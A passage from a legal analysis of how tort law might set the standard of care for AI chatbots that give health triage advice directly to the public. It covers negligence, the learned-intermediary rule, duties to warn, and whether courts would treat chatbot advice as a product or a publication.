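# Standards of care for AI systems that give health advice directly to the public

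## What is a standard of care, and which systems does the question concern?

A standard of care is the level of care that tort law requires of someone who owes a duty to another person. Someone who falls below that standard breaches the duty. Tort law is the branch of law under which an injured person can sue for compensation. A driver owes other road users the care of a reasonable driver, and a surgeon owes her patients the care of a competent surgeon. Details differ between countries and between US states, but the basic scheme is much the same in American and British courts.

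Health advice used to come mostly from doctors, nurses and pharmacists, whose standards of care courts worked out long ago, or from books and leaflets. Much of it now comes from software, with no clinician involved. Some programs ask a fixed series of questions, while others, like OpenAI's ChatGPT, answer in conversation. Either kind may tell a person with chest pain whether to call an ambulance or wait for an appointment. The level of care that the law requires of the software's developer is unsettled.

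### Negligence, malpractice and product liability

Suppose a 58-year-old man feels tightness in his chest at nine in the evening and rings his clinic's advice line. The nurse asks two questions, decides that he has indigestion, and tells him to see his doctor in the next day or two. He is actually having a heart attack. By the time he reaches hospital the following afternoon, he has lost heart muscle that prompt treatment would have saved.

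To win a negligence suit, he must show that each of four elements is more likely than not: duty, breach, causation and harm. He can easily show duty, because the nurse took his call as part of her job. If the clinic employs her, it is also liable for her mistakes. For breach, he must show that she gave him less care than the law required, perhaps because she never asked whether the pain had spread to his arm or jaw. For causation, he must show that he would have gone to the emergency department if she had told him to, and that going would have prevented the harm, which is the damage to his heart muscle.

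If any element is missing, the claim fails. Had the pain been indigestion, the nurse's two questions would have been just as careless, but he would have had no claim because he was not harmed. If his symptoms were so unusual that a careful nurse would also have missed the heart attack, he was harmed, but the nurse did not breach the standard of care. A court examines one call and one injury, which is very different from measuring how often a nurse or a machine is wrong over thousands of calls.

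How much care the law requires depends on the kind of claim. In ordinary negligence, a defendant must act as a reasonable person would in the same circumstances, and jurors can usually apply that standard from their own experience. In professional malpractice, which is negligence by a member of a profession, the defendant must act as a competent practitioner of the same kind would with the same resources. Jurors do not know what a competent triage nurse asks about chest pain, so expert witnesses tell them. In effect, the profession's own practice sets the standard, and a practitioner who did what a respectable minority of colleagues would have done is usually not liable.

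In product liability cases, courts examine the product sold. American courts developed this approach in the 1960s because people injured by faulty goods had trouble proving that the manufacturer had been careless. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, set out the rule in 1965 that a business that sells an unreasonably dangerous defective product is liable for the injuries it causes, however careful the business was. Courts recognise three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect affects individual items from an otherwise sound production line, so the category hardly fits software that every customer uses in the same form. A design defect affects every item, and courts identify it either by asking what consumers would expect or by weighing the design's risks against its benefits. The third kind, failure to warn, covers products whose sellers did not adequately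 disclose the risks.

Suppose the man types his complaint into a chatbot instead, and gets the same answer that the nurse gave. In an ordinary negligence claim, the court would look at how the developer tested the system, what it knew about missed emergencies, and whether it released the system anyway. The man would not need a contract with the developer, because American courts dropped that requirement for manufacturers in the early twentieth century. In a malpractice claim, the court would compare the chatbot's answer with what a competent nurse would have said, but this assumes that a software company can owe a professional's duty. In a product liability claim, the man might argue that a more safely designed chatbot would have asked about his arm and jaw before suggesting anything short of the emergency department. He would first have to persuade the court that a chatbot's answer is a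 product.

Causation is also harder to establish, because the answer depended on how he described the pain, and the chatbot might have answered the same words differently an hour later.

### Triage and its two errors

What the nurse was doing is triage: deciding how urgently, and where, a person should be seen. The course of action that she recommended is the disposition. Triage schemes differ in how finely they divide urgency, but a scale with four levels is enough for most purposes:

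1. Stay at home and look after yourself.
2. See a doctor within weeks.
3. See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.
4. Go to the emergency department now.

Under-triage means recommending less urgent care than a case needs, as the nurse did when she gave the man with the heart attack level 3 instead of level 4. Over-triage means recommending more urgent care than a case needs. Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* reports that researchers found both errors when they tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's chatbot for health questions. For emergencies such as diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that is fatal if untreated, the system recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It recommended the same for a three-day sore throat that needed only care at home.

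An under-triage rate means little unless the reader knows what it is a share of. Suppose that 1,000 people consult a system in one night, 40 of them need the emergency department, and the system sends 10 of those 40 to slower care. The under-triage rate is 25% of the people who needed emergency care, or 1% of all users. Both figures are correct, but a developer would naturally prefer to publish the second. The first is the useful one for safety, because it gives the chance that the system fails a person in real danger.

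The under-triage rate also means little without the over-triage rate. A system that sent everybody to the emergency department would never under-triage anyone, but it would be useless and would do harm, including to people who never used it. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026), a set of test cases for chatbots that advise patients, cites research linking crowded emergency departments with delayed care and worse outcomes. Any triage system, human or not, usually has to accept more of one error to reduce the other.

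### Three kinds of system

The oldest kind is the rule-based symptom checker, a website or app that asks the user structured questions, follows paths its makers set in advance, and returns possible conditions, a disposition (the level of care to seek), or both. The same answers normally lead to the same result, so these systems are fairly easy to check. An auditor writes a patient case with an agreed correct answer (a vignette), enters it, and sees whether the disposition matches. Hua and colleagues describe this as the older way of evaluating triage software, in which the possible outcomes are emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care.

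General-purpose chatbots, by contrast, have no fixed list of questions to ask or levels of care to recommend. Each is built on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce plausible continuations of whatever the user writes. Hua and colleagues give the example of a user who writes only, "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" Nobody could judge the urgency from that message alone. If the person then mentions weakness on one side of the body, it is an emergency; if they skipped lunch and soon felt better, a little self-care may be enough. The chatbot should therefore ask for more detail and briefly mention danger signs.

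When Hua and colleagues sent the message to ChatGPT in May 2026, it first advised sitting down and sipping water, then listed many circumstances in which to call 911, and only then asked some questions. Each part is sensible, but a dizzy reader could interpret the answer as level 1 or level 4, and it is hard to say which disposition the system gave.

Other chatbots are sold specifically for health. The best known is ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI announced on 7 January 2026 as a separate space within ChatGPT for health and wellness (*Introducing ChatGPT Health*, 2026). Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik compared it with ordinary ChatGPT in *Emerging shadow health systems* (2026) and found the same underlying model in both. The health version differed in that users could connect their medical records and health apps, OpenAI evaluated the answers against criteria that physicians had helped to write,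 and health conversations had extra privacy protection. OpenAI presented neither version as a medical device. Anthropic, Microsoft and Google's Fitbit have launched comparable services.

General chatbots and health chatbots were already hard to tell apart, and the distinction has become less clear. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that among people with early access to the health space, more than 70% of health conversations took place outside it. People asked about their health while discussing other things, such as recipes. So when OpenAI opened the feature to adults across the United States in July 2026, on both free and paid plans, it let users draw on their connected records in any conversation. This complicates any rule that depends on a product's purpose. European device law, for example, relies on the purpose the manufacturer intended, but the same model in the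 same window may help someone plan dinner and then assess their chest pain.

### Who uses them, and why

About a third of American adults now take health questions to a chatbot. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March and found that 32% had done so in the past year. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June, found that 34% ever do so. Use is growing quickly. Another KFF (2026) poll, in May, found that 29% used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years before.

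Much of this use is unrelated to triage, such as questions about lab results, diets and treatments that a doctor has already proposed. But both surveys included questions close to triage. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 15% of adults use chatbots to help decide whether to go to a doctor, and KFF's earlier poll put the figure for the past year at 16%. The agreement between two separate polls is reassuring, and the figures amount to roughly 40 million people. A quarter of adults told Pew that they use chatbots to work out what is causing their symptoms.

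OpenAI's counts are larger because they cover the whole world and every kind of health question. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (January 2026) reported that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about healthcare. By July, the company was counting over 300 million people a week, up from 230 million in January, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. But YouGov found that only 8% of Americans turn first to AI tools for health information, while 24% start with a search engine and 22% with a health professional.

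Speed is the most common attraction. In KFF's earlier poll, 65% of those who had used AI for health called quick or immediate information a major reason. The cost of seeing a provider was a major reason for 19%, and 18% said they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment, including 38% of users under 30. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) reports a large difference by income in a Gallup survey of 5,660 adults in late 2025. Among recent users earning under $24,000 a year, 32% had turned to AI because they could not pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% of those earning $180,000 or more.

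People also use these systems when clinics are closed or hospitals are far away. OpenAI reported that seven in ten health conversations in the United States take place outside clinic hours, but it counted only 8am to 5pm as clinic hours, which leaves 15 hours of every day outside them. Better evidence comes from a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, cited by Hua and colleagues, in which questions about personal symptoms increased in the evening and at night. OpenAI also counted more than 580,000 healthcare messages a week from places over 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital.

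### The missing clinician

When a hospital uses software to help with a diagnosis, a doctor normally reads the output before it affects the patient's care, and can overrule it. Much of medical law assumes that a doctor is involved in this way. Under the American learned-intermediary rule, for example, a drug maker meets its duty to warn by warning the prescribing doctor. When someone asks a chatbot about a symptom, no doctor reviews the answer before that person uses it to decide whether to seek care.

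OpenAI says ChatGPT supports medical care without replacing it, and the company encourages people to discuss medical decisions with their healthcare provider. In KFF's earlier poll, 58% of those who had asked AI about their physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Following up later is a reasonable check on an answer about a lab result, but it may be too late for someone having a heart attack. West Health reported that, because of what the AI had told them, 14% of recent users had not seen a provider they would otherwise have seen. Some of those visits were surely unnecessary, but the survey cannot distinguish them from the ones that mattered.

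The check is often least likely to work for people who came to the chatbot because they had no doctor to ask. Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik argue that these people are more exposed to under-triage and false reassurance, and have fewer chances to show the advice to a professional who might catch the mistake.

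## Does the learned-intermediary rule protect a developer when no clinician is involved?

A company that sells a dangerous product normally has to warn the people who will use it. The learned-intermediary rule is an exception that lets a drug maker warn the prescribing doctor instead. American courts created it in the 1960s and later extended it to medical devices. If the warning to the doctor was adequate, a patient who never heard about a side effect cannot sue the manufacturer for failure to warn.

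When someone types a symptom into a health chatbot and sees no clinician, no one fills the doctor's role in the learned-intermediary rule. The developer would find very little support in nearly sixty years of court decisions for claiming the rule's protection. It is harder to say whether the rule applies when the user sees a doctor afterwards, and harder still to say what a developer should tell users directly.

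The learned-intermediary rule is American. Xu (2026) explains in *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* that EU countries have no exact equivalent and rely instead on professional negligence law and the EU's Product Liability Directive.

### The rule and its premises

The standard modern statement of the rule is section 6(d) of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, which the American Law Institute published in 1998. Under that section, a drug or device is legally unsafe if its manufacturer does not give reasonable warnings of foreseeable risks to the right audience. That audience is usually the prescriber and other health-care providers who can act to reduce the risk. The section also contains the main limit on the rule, which is that the warnings must go to the patient when the manufacturer knows, or has reason to know, that providers will not be able to reduce the risk.

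Judges tend to explain the rule in the words of John Minor Wisdom, who wrote the opinion in *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* for a federal appeals court in 1974. The Supreme Court of New Jersey, in *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories Inc* (1999), and the Supreme Court of Texas, in *Centocor, Inc. v. Patricia and Thomas Hamilton* (2012), both quoted him at length, although they disagreed with each other. Wisdom argued that prescription drugs are complicated and affect people differently, and that a doctor, who knows both the drug and the patient, can weigh the benefits and dangers for that person. Makers of over-the-counter medicines, by contrast, have to warn the buyer. But the rule did not protect the manufacturer in *Reyes*, which concerned a mass polio vaccination programme where people took the vaccine without seeing a doctor of their own.

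Wisdom's argument assumes four things about the doctor:

- She knows the patient.
- She can weigh the product's risks for that patient.
- She controls access, because the patient cannot lawfully get the product without her.
- She passes the warning on. As Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, point out, malpractice and informed-consent law hold her responsible if she does not.

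The New Jersey court also listed the difficulty manufacturers once had in reaching patients. The Texas court thought this was irrelevant. In its view, manufacturers could reach patients if they had to, but patients were better off hearing the warning from their own doctor.

Most states follow the rule. In 2012, the Texas court counted at least 35 states whose highest courts had adopted it in some form or cited it with approval, and found that only West Virginia's had rejected it altogether.

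A developer would have to stretch the rule to rely on it, because a chatbot is not a prescription drug or, according to its developer, a medical device. Texas courts apply a looser test to ordinary products. In an earlier case, a man sued Alcoa after the cap flew off a soda bottle and hit him in the eye. Alcoa had made the machine that fitted the caps, and a separate company, the bottler, ran it. The court allowed Alcoa to rely on the bottler to warn customers, but only if the bottler had proper training, understood the danger and was able to pass the warning on. The test is whether the manufacturer had good reason to expect that its warning would reach the people at risk. A developer that sells software to hospitals for their doctors to use could plausibly meet that test, but one that offers a chatbot directly to the public has no intermediary to pass its warning on.

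### When courts have required a direct warning

The closest precedent is probably the Ninth Circuit's *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968). In March 1963 Glynn Davis, a healthy man of 39, took an oral polio vaccine at a mass clinic in West Yellowstone, Montana. The town had no doctor, so a pharmacist gave out the vaccine. Six months earlier the US Surgeon General had reported that this type of vaccine appeared to cause polio in a very small number of people, mostly adults. Wyeth's salesman had told the local medical society about the report, and the company put excerpts from it in a leaflet with each bottle of 100 doses. The pharmacist did not read the leaflet and Davis never saw it. He did see posters urging the town to "KO Polio", which did not mention any risk. Within a month he had symptoms of polio, which left him paralysed from the waist down.

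The Ninth Circuit held that Wyeth had a duty to make sure warnings reached the people taking its vaccine. The vaccine was officially a prescription drug, but no doctor weighed its risks for each person who came to the clinic. The court compared this to selling medicine over the counter, where warning the shop is not enough and the manufacturer has to put the warning on the label.

Wyeth replied that its customer was the medical society, which had chosen to go ahead. The court held that Wyeth could not decide for everyone who came to the clinic that the risk was worth taking, or leave that decision to the society. It had to warn people itself or oblige the society to do so.

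This part of *Davis* matters when a hospital or insurer buys a symptom checker and puts it on its website. The buyer may employ hundreds of clinicians, but if none of them sees what the user types, the user is in much the same position as Davis. On the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the developer would have to put a warning on the screen or require the buyer to provide one.

Six years later, *Reyes* reached the same result. People taking the vaccine needed either a warning they could understand or a medical judgment about their own case. Later decisions kept this exception narrow. When a child's own doctor prescribed a vaccine and the doctor's nurse gave it in the office, the same appeals court applied the ordinary rule because there was a doctor-patient relationship.

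A minority of courts have also required direct warnings for oral contraceptives. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court reasoned that a woman usually chooses the pill herself and sees her doctor about it only once a year, so the doctor plays a fairly passive part. Many chatbot users also have a doctor who is only occasionally and passively involved in their care.

Advertising has caused more disagreement. *Perez* concerned Norplant, a contraceptive consisting of six small capsules that a doctor implants under the skin of the arm. The plaintiffs said that Wyeth had advertised it to women on television and in magazines such as *Glamour* without mentioning that removal could be painful and leave scars. At that stage, the New Jersey court had to assume that this was true. It held, by five votes to two, that a manufacturer that markets a drug directly to patients must also warn them directly.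 The industry had spent $1.3 billion on consumer advertising in 1998, so it was able to reach patients. It could not safely rely on doctors to warn them. In a 1997 survey of 1,000 patients by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), only a third had heard from their doctors about dangerous side effects of drugs they were taking. The court softened the new duty by presuming that a manufacturer had met it if its advertising complied with FDA rules. The two dissenting judges thought that the state legislature had already settled the matter in the manufacturers' favour.

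Few courts have followed New Jersey. In *Centocor*, Patricia Hamilton was receiving an infusion of Remicade, a drug for Crohn's disease, when a nurse showed her a video in which the manufacturer called side effects extremely rare and did not mention the lupus-like condition she later developed. She won about $4.6 million at trial. A Texas court of appeals upheld most of the award and created an exception to the rule for advertising directly to patients. The Supreme Court of Texas reversed. Hamilton had agreed to the treatment before she saw the video, and the manufacturer had warned her doctors about that side effect. The court left open whether an exception might apply to a manufacturer that deliberately misled patients.

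The Texas decision should not reassure a developer. The two courts disagreed about how far advertising had weakened the doctor's role, but both cases involved products that patients could get only through a doctor. The Texas court defended the rule because "doctors are best suited to communicate the risks and benefits" of drugs that they alone can prescribe. When no prescription is needed, that reasoning supports a direct warning, as the New Jersey court's does.

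### Three ways for the advice to arrive

Etkin and Joralemon describe two pathways for AI that advises on medicines. In the first, the software supports a clinician, for example by flagging drug interactions in an electronic health record, and the clinician decides how to respond. The learned-intermediary rule may still protect the developer in this case. In the second, a chatbot advises the patient directly, so the basis for the rule disappears. Etkin and Joralemon report that courts have consistently held that the manufacturer must warn the patient when there is no intermediary.

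In an example Etkin and Joralemon give, researchers asked ChatGPT whether a patient could take Paxlovid, a Covid treatment, with verapamil, a heart and blood-pressure drug. The chatbot reported no interaction, but an ingredient of Paxlovid slows the breakdown of verapamil, which can make blood pressure fall dangerously. A patient at home probably would not recognise the danger, though Etkin and Joralemon say any prescriber who saw the answer would.

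Many people fall between these pathways, because they ask a chatbot first and see a doctor later.

| Premise of the rule | AI advises a clinician | AI advises a user who later sees a clinician | AI advises a user who sees nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinician knows the patient | Usually | Yes, but only from the appointment onwards | No; the software has only what the user types or uploads |
| The clinician can weigh the risk | Sometimes; she may be unable to check the output | Only if she learns about the advice | No; the user weighs it alone |
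| The clinician controls access | Yes; the patient gets nothing until she approves it | No; the user has the advice already and may have acted on it | No |
| The clinician passes on the warning | Yes, if the developer has warned her | Unlikely; the developer has probably never contacted her | No; only the developer can warn the user |

Even a clinician who sees the output first may not be able to check it well. Tschider (2025), in *Healthcare AI's Unlearned Intermediaries*, argues that the FDA's approach to medical AI may do little to prevent injuries. She still expects courts to reject injured patients' claims, because judges will assume that the FDA's process was adequate and that doctors had the expertise to catch any remaining mistakes.

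Xu goes further and calls the rule a categorical mismatch for opaque generative AI. In a hypothetical case, an 82-year-old who weighs 58 kg and has poor kidney function needs the blood thinner apixaban. The prescribing information recommends half the usual dose for patients who meet at least two of three criteria for age, weight and kidney function, and this patient meets all three. The software recommends the full dose, citing guideline language that does not exist. A busy doctor approves it, and the patient has a severe bleed. Xu concludes that the developer is better placed than the doctor to detect this kind of failure.

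The example is not ideal for the argument because the doctor could have found the error by looking up the dose. She lacked time and a reason to be suspicious. The objection is stronger for an output she cannot check, such as a risk score derived from patterns in a scan that no human can see. The rule therefore still makes some sense for a good deal of clinical software.

At least one court has taken the conventional view, in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, a case about software for preventing heart disease. Black's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* reports that the licence gave the clinic the final say on reading scans and making diagnoses, and that the court held the developer owed no duty of care on those matters. A consumer chatbot's terms of use can hardly give a clinic the final say, since the user is the only other party to them.

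A clinician may also be present in name only. In another of Xu's hypothetical cases, a clinic uses a chatbot to assess suicide risk and requires a clinician's review only when the score exceeds a threshold. Clinicians have accepted 99% of the low-risk results over the past year. A patient whom the chatbot wrongly classes as low-risk effectively has no intermediary. The official commentary on section 6(d) covers similar situations. A manufacturer may have to warn the patient directly if the provider has a "much-diminished role" in evaluating the risk or making the decision.

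### Arguments for keeping the rule

The best argument for developers is that a doctor would correct any mistake the chatbot makes. KFF found that most people who ask AI about their physical health follow up with a doctor or other provider, and a chatbot can also display a notice advising every user to consult a doctor. On this view, the arrangement is much like a drug advertisement that ends with "talk to your doctor".

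However, a patient who sees the drug advertisement has to talk to a doctor to get the drug. A chatbot user already has the advice that might hurt him, and the notice does not stop him from acting on it.

Notices telling users to see a doctor may not work as warnings. The New Jersey court cited research on drug advertisements suggesting that people often read "see your doctor" as reassurance that their condition is treatable rather than as a reason to be careful.

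A notice of this kind is close to useless for triage. The man with tightness in his chest is asking the chatbot whether he needs a doctor tonight. If it advises him to see one in the next day or two, and displays a notice underneath to consult a doctor about any medical concern, he will reasonably think that waiting is consistent with both.

A later appointment offers more protection, at least when the harm is slow to develop. Someone who stops taking a cholesterol drug on a chatbot's advice will probably be fine until her next check-up. But the rule protects a manufacturer only if it gave the doctor an adequate warning, and a chatbot's developer usually does not know who the user's doctor is. The doctor may not know that the patient used a chatbot. Etkin and Joralemon cite an American Medical Association survey of nearly 1,700 physicians, in which 29% had never had a patient tell them about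 using AI. Research on herbal and similar remedies has likewise found that patients disclose these only about a third of the time, often because the clinician does not ask.

Etkin and Joralemon think malpractice law may eventually require doctors to ask patients about their use of chatbots. American clinicians already have to find out everything a patient is taking, including supplements, but this does not reliably reveal a drug she has stopped because of a chatbot, one she is thinking of starting, or a diagnosis she has worked out with its help. Asking about chatbots at the start of the appointment might reveal these things.

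If the doctor should have asked and did not, she may be liable too, but the developer may still be liable. The New Jersey court considered a similar problem, in which a diabetic patient asks for an advertised drug that is dangerous for diabetics and an overworked doctor prescribes it without checking. The court held that neither the doctor nor the manufacturer should escape liability entirely, and left the jury to divide responsibility between them. So a later doctor's negligence can reduce what the developer has to pay, and in some cases might break the chain of causation, but it does not change whom the developer had to warn.

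The law firm Winston & Strawn, in *A New Intermediary* (2025), raises the possibility that software should count as the learned intermediary if it replaces the doctor. This is more plausible now that software is starting to meet some of the rule's premises. ChatGPT Health can link to medical records, which gives it some knowledge of the patient, although Lutes and Hughes note in *When the Front Door Is an Algorithm* that it stops short of making diagnoses. In Utah, a pilot scheme allows a platform called Doctronic to renew certain prescriptions, so the software there also controls access to those drugs.

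Treating software as the learned intermediary might suit drug manufacturers, but it would expose developers to liability. The rule passes the duty to inform the patient to the doctor, and the patient can sue a doctor who neglects it for malpractice. If software took over the doctor's role, someone would have to take on that duty too, most obviously the developer.

### What the user would still have to prove

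None of this makes a developer liable by itself. The Texas court explained that the rule determines only whom a manufacturer has to warn. A manufacturer that gives doctors a misleading warning can be liable even where the rule applies, and a developer that has to warn users directly meets that duty by giving them a good warning. When the premises of the rule are absent, it "simply drops out of the calculus", as the New Jersey court put it, quoting a case about nicotine patches, and general principles of tort law apply. Etkin and Joralemon consider it unsettled which of those principles will govern AI developers.

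The rule also applies only to claims about warnings. A user who alleges that the developer designed the chatbot badly or tested it carelessly has a separate claim, whether or not a doctor was involved. But courts look at what a claim alleges, whatever the claim is called. Patricia Hamilton also sued for negligence and fraud, and the Texas court applied the rule to every claim because they were all based on the manufacturer's failure to disclose information.

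To win a failure-to-warn claim, the man with chest pain would have to show that the developer's warning was inadequate and that a better one would have sent him to hospital. The second point is often the hardest part of such cases. The New Jersey court quoted a commentator's view that it may be almost impossible to predict how extra information would have affected a given person.

In *Himes v. Somatics* (2024), a medical device case Xu describes, the California Supreme Court kept the learned-intermediary rule but made it somewhat easier for patients to prove that an inadequate warning caused their injury. Instead of showing that a stronger warning would have changed the doctor's recommendation, a patient can show that the doctor would have passed the warning on and that a prudent patient would then have refused the treatment. If a court applied the same approach to a chatbot with no doctor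 involved, it would have to ask only what a prudent user would have done. The developer would presumably argue that users ignore warnings, so a better one would have made no difference.

### What would an adequate warning tell the user?

New Jersey's product liability statute defines an adequate warning as one that a reasonably prudent person would have given in the circumstances and that communicates the product's dangers and how to use it safely. The warning must also take account of what its intended readers ordinarily know. A prescription drug warning is intended for a doctor, while a chatbot's is intended for almost anyone with a phone, including people who don't know that a heart attack can feel like indigestion.

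A line at the bottom of the screen saying that AI can make mistakes would fall far short of an adequate warning. The Ninth Circuit wanted people to know both that the risk existed and how large it was. For triage, the developer would at least have to disclose that the system sometimes recommends waiting in a real emergency, how often it did so in tests, and which symptoms need an ambulance regardless of what the chatbot says.

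The rarity of missed emergencies might not excuse a developer from warning about them. In *Davis*, Wyeth argued that a risk of less than one case per million doses was too small to mention, and lost. The court rejected a purely statistical approach because the harm was so serious and Davis had a real choice. Adults were catching polio naturally at a rate of only about 0.9 per million that year, so his risk was roughly the same with or without the vaccine. Someone deciding whether to trust a chatbot about chest pain also has a real choice, since they could ring a nurse or go to hospital. The court did accept that some risks are too minor to need a warning, and that a manufacturer cannot warn about dangers that are still unknown. It held that Wyeth's duty began once the evidence emerged, which for a chatbot would presumably be no later than the developer's own test results.

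Developers seem to be moving in the opposite direction. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Patients Are Seeking Illicit Drug Advice from AI* reports that the share of AI responses with a medical disclaimer fell from an average of 26% in 2022 to under 1% in 2025. That figure covers only the responses, so it would not count a notice elsewhere on the screen or in the terms of use. But users are much less likely to read the terms of use, and such terms have not been a reliable defence. According to Etkin and Joralemon, they did not stop a federal court from treating a Character.AI chatbot as a product in 2025.

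Users may not have lost much when the disclaimers went. People often do not read warnings, even about treatments they are about to receive. The pharmacist in West Yellowstone did not read Wyeth's leaflet, and Hamilton testified that she never looked in the box that came with her video. In one experiment that Etkin and Joralemon describe, members of the public could not reliably tell inaccurate AI answers from doctors' answers, and found them about equally trustworthy. In a 2024 survey of 2,406 American adults, 21.5% had used ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of those users had changed their medication because of it. Neither study measured the effect of a disclaimer, but standard wording is unlikely to deter people who trust a chatbot enough to change their medication.

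Stanford Law School's *Consent All the Way Down* makes a related argument about proposals to tell patients when AI plays a part in their care. It argues that notice-and-consent schemes fail when they require abilities most people lack. A warning that gives the system's error rate could fail for the same reason if a frightened person has to work out what that rate means for them.

The commentary to the 1965 Restatement, which the Ninth Circuit reproduced in *Davis*, allows a seller who gives a warning to assume that people will read and follow it. A developer could therefore meet its duty to warn with a notice that hardly anyone acts on, as long as the content was adequate. A court using New Jersey's definition would have some room to decide otherwise, because it would have to consider what the users were like.

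Unlike a vaccine bottle or package insert, a chatbot can tailor its warning to what the user has just typed. A 58-year-old who mentions tightness in his chest needs to hear that it could be a heart attack, that the chatbot cannot rule one out, and that he should go to the emergency department now. This warning is far more likely to help him than a general notice. It is also the correct triage advice, so if the chatbot leaves it out, his real complaint is about the answer it gave him.

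## Would a court judge the advice as a product, a publication or a professional's work?

If the man with chest pain sues over the answer itself, the court has to decide whether to treat it as a product, a publication or a professional's work. Tort law has no category for software that gives medical advice, so judges will reason by analogy. They would compare the answer with a safer version if they treat it as a product, or with what a competent professional would have said if they treat it as a professional's work. If they treat it as a publication, they will usually make no comparison, because American law rarely holds a publisher liable for false information that a reader acts on.

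Under American law, the man can plead several theories at once and see which survive, as the people now suing OpenAI have done. The classification still matters because it affects whether he must prove that the developer was careless, whether the developer can invoke free speech, and how much of the blame falls on him for believing what he read.

### The advice as a product

Jamie Lanphear, a product liability defence lawyer at Reed Smith, explains that software has never fitted easily into product liability because courts traditionally saw it as intangible, often licensed or free, and prone to faults that look more like bad service than bad manufacturing. She thinks this view is eroding, and finds several lines of reasoning in the recent cases. Some judges ask whether each alleged fault has a physical counterpart, as a federal court in California did in 2023 in litigation over teenagers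 and social media. Others look at the whole platform. In 2024 a federal court in Florida held that the dating app Grindr was a product because its maker had designed it, mass-marketed it and profited from it, though Lanphear points out that books and newspapers are also designed, mass-marketed and sold for profit.

A third approach separates the software's design from what it expresses. The leading example is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a federal court in Florida decided in May 2025. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, had killed himself after becoming emotionally dependent on a Character.AI chatbot, and his mother sued. In the motion reproduced in George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), the company argued that product liability law does not apply to a service or to "intangible content and ideas". Judge Anne Conway let the product claims go ahead.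 She held that the app was a product for claims that arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. The mother could therefore sue over the app's failure to check users' ages, for example.

One trial judge issued the *Garcia* ruling at an early stage of the case, when she had to assume that the mother's allegations were true. No appeals court will review it. According to *AI in Health Care* (2026), a briefing by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, Character.AI and Google reportedly settled with five families in January 2026.

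The distinction in *Garcia* is also harder to apply to triage. A missing age check has nothing to do with the chatbot's words, but if a chatbot tells the man that his pain is probably indigestion, the sentence that injured him is itself expression. He would have to argue that the fault lies in a system that reassures users without first asking about danger signs, or in training that rewarded agreeable answers. A sceptical judge could reply that both arguments are indirect ways of saying the words were wrong.

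California matters most here because many of the suits against OpenAI are in its state courts. In 2023, a California state court held that social media platforms are not products for product liability purposes, but it allowed a negligence claim by young users to proceed. Other trial judges need not follow that decision, but it suggests that a plaintiff who loses the product argument can still try to prove negligence.

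If the chatbot is a product, a plaintiff in California can win on either of the two tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it did not perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court confined this test to failures that people can judge from everyday experience. Ordinary consumers know that a car should not explode while stopped at a traffic light, but they do not know how its frame should behave in a particular collision. By analogy, jurors could probably use their own experience to judge a chatbot that called crushing chest pain harmless. They would have more trouble judging one that failed to recognise a heart attack from a vague complaint of tightness. Low expectations could also help the developer, since chatbots are widely known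 to make mistakes.

The risk-utility test suits complicated designs better. Jurors weigh the severity and likelihood of the danger against the cost, feasibility and disadvantages of a safer design. The 1998 Restatement requires the plaintiff to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. California law is more favorable to plaintiffs because it treats feasibility as one factor among several, and once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

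For a triage system, the alternative design also has drawbacks. Take the 1,000 people from the earlier example, of whom 40 need the emergency department and 10 are wrongly told to wait. Suppose a redesigned system would miss only 4 of the 40 but would send another 90 people to hospital unnecessarily. The plaintiff is one of the six people the redesign would have caught, and the jury will have heard about him in detail, while the 90 will not be in court. Under the risk-utility test, their unnecessary visits still count against the redesign, and a competent defence lawyer will tell the jury about them.

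The alternative must also have been feasible when the developer supplied the system. ArentFox Schiff notes that in May 2026 OpenAI announced a model with 71% fewer factual problems in health answers, after more than 260 physicians had reviewed over 700,000 responses. A plaintiff injured in 2025 would want to use this as evidence. Whether the jury sees it can depend on whether the court treats the advice as a product. California's rules generally exclude evidence of later improvements in negligence cases, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make them, but the state's Supreme Court has allowed such evidence in strict liability cases since 1974.

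### The advice as a publication

In 1988 two people in California, Wilhelm Winter and Cynthia Zheng, used *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to look for wild mushrooms. They became critically ill after eating what they picked, and both needed liver transplants. They sued the book's American publisher, G.P. Putnam's Sons, alleging that its descriptions of deadly species were misleading. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that had ruled for the person harmed by the polio vaccine in *Davis*, ruled against them.

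The court gave two reasons. Product liability law deals with tangible things, but the plaintiffs objected to the ideas in the book, not its paper or binding. The court also reasoned that people might stop sharing ideas if publishers were strictly liable for them. The negligence claim failed too, because a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of what it publishes unless it takes that duty on. Courts had already said much the same about medical texts. In *Jones v. J.B. Lippincott* (1988), a nursing student injured herself by treating her constipation with a remedy from a nursing textbook, and a federal court in Maryland dismissed her claim against the publisher.

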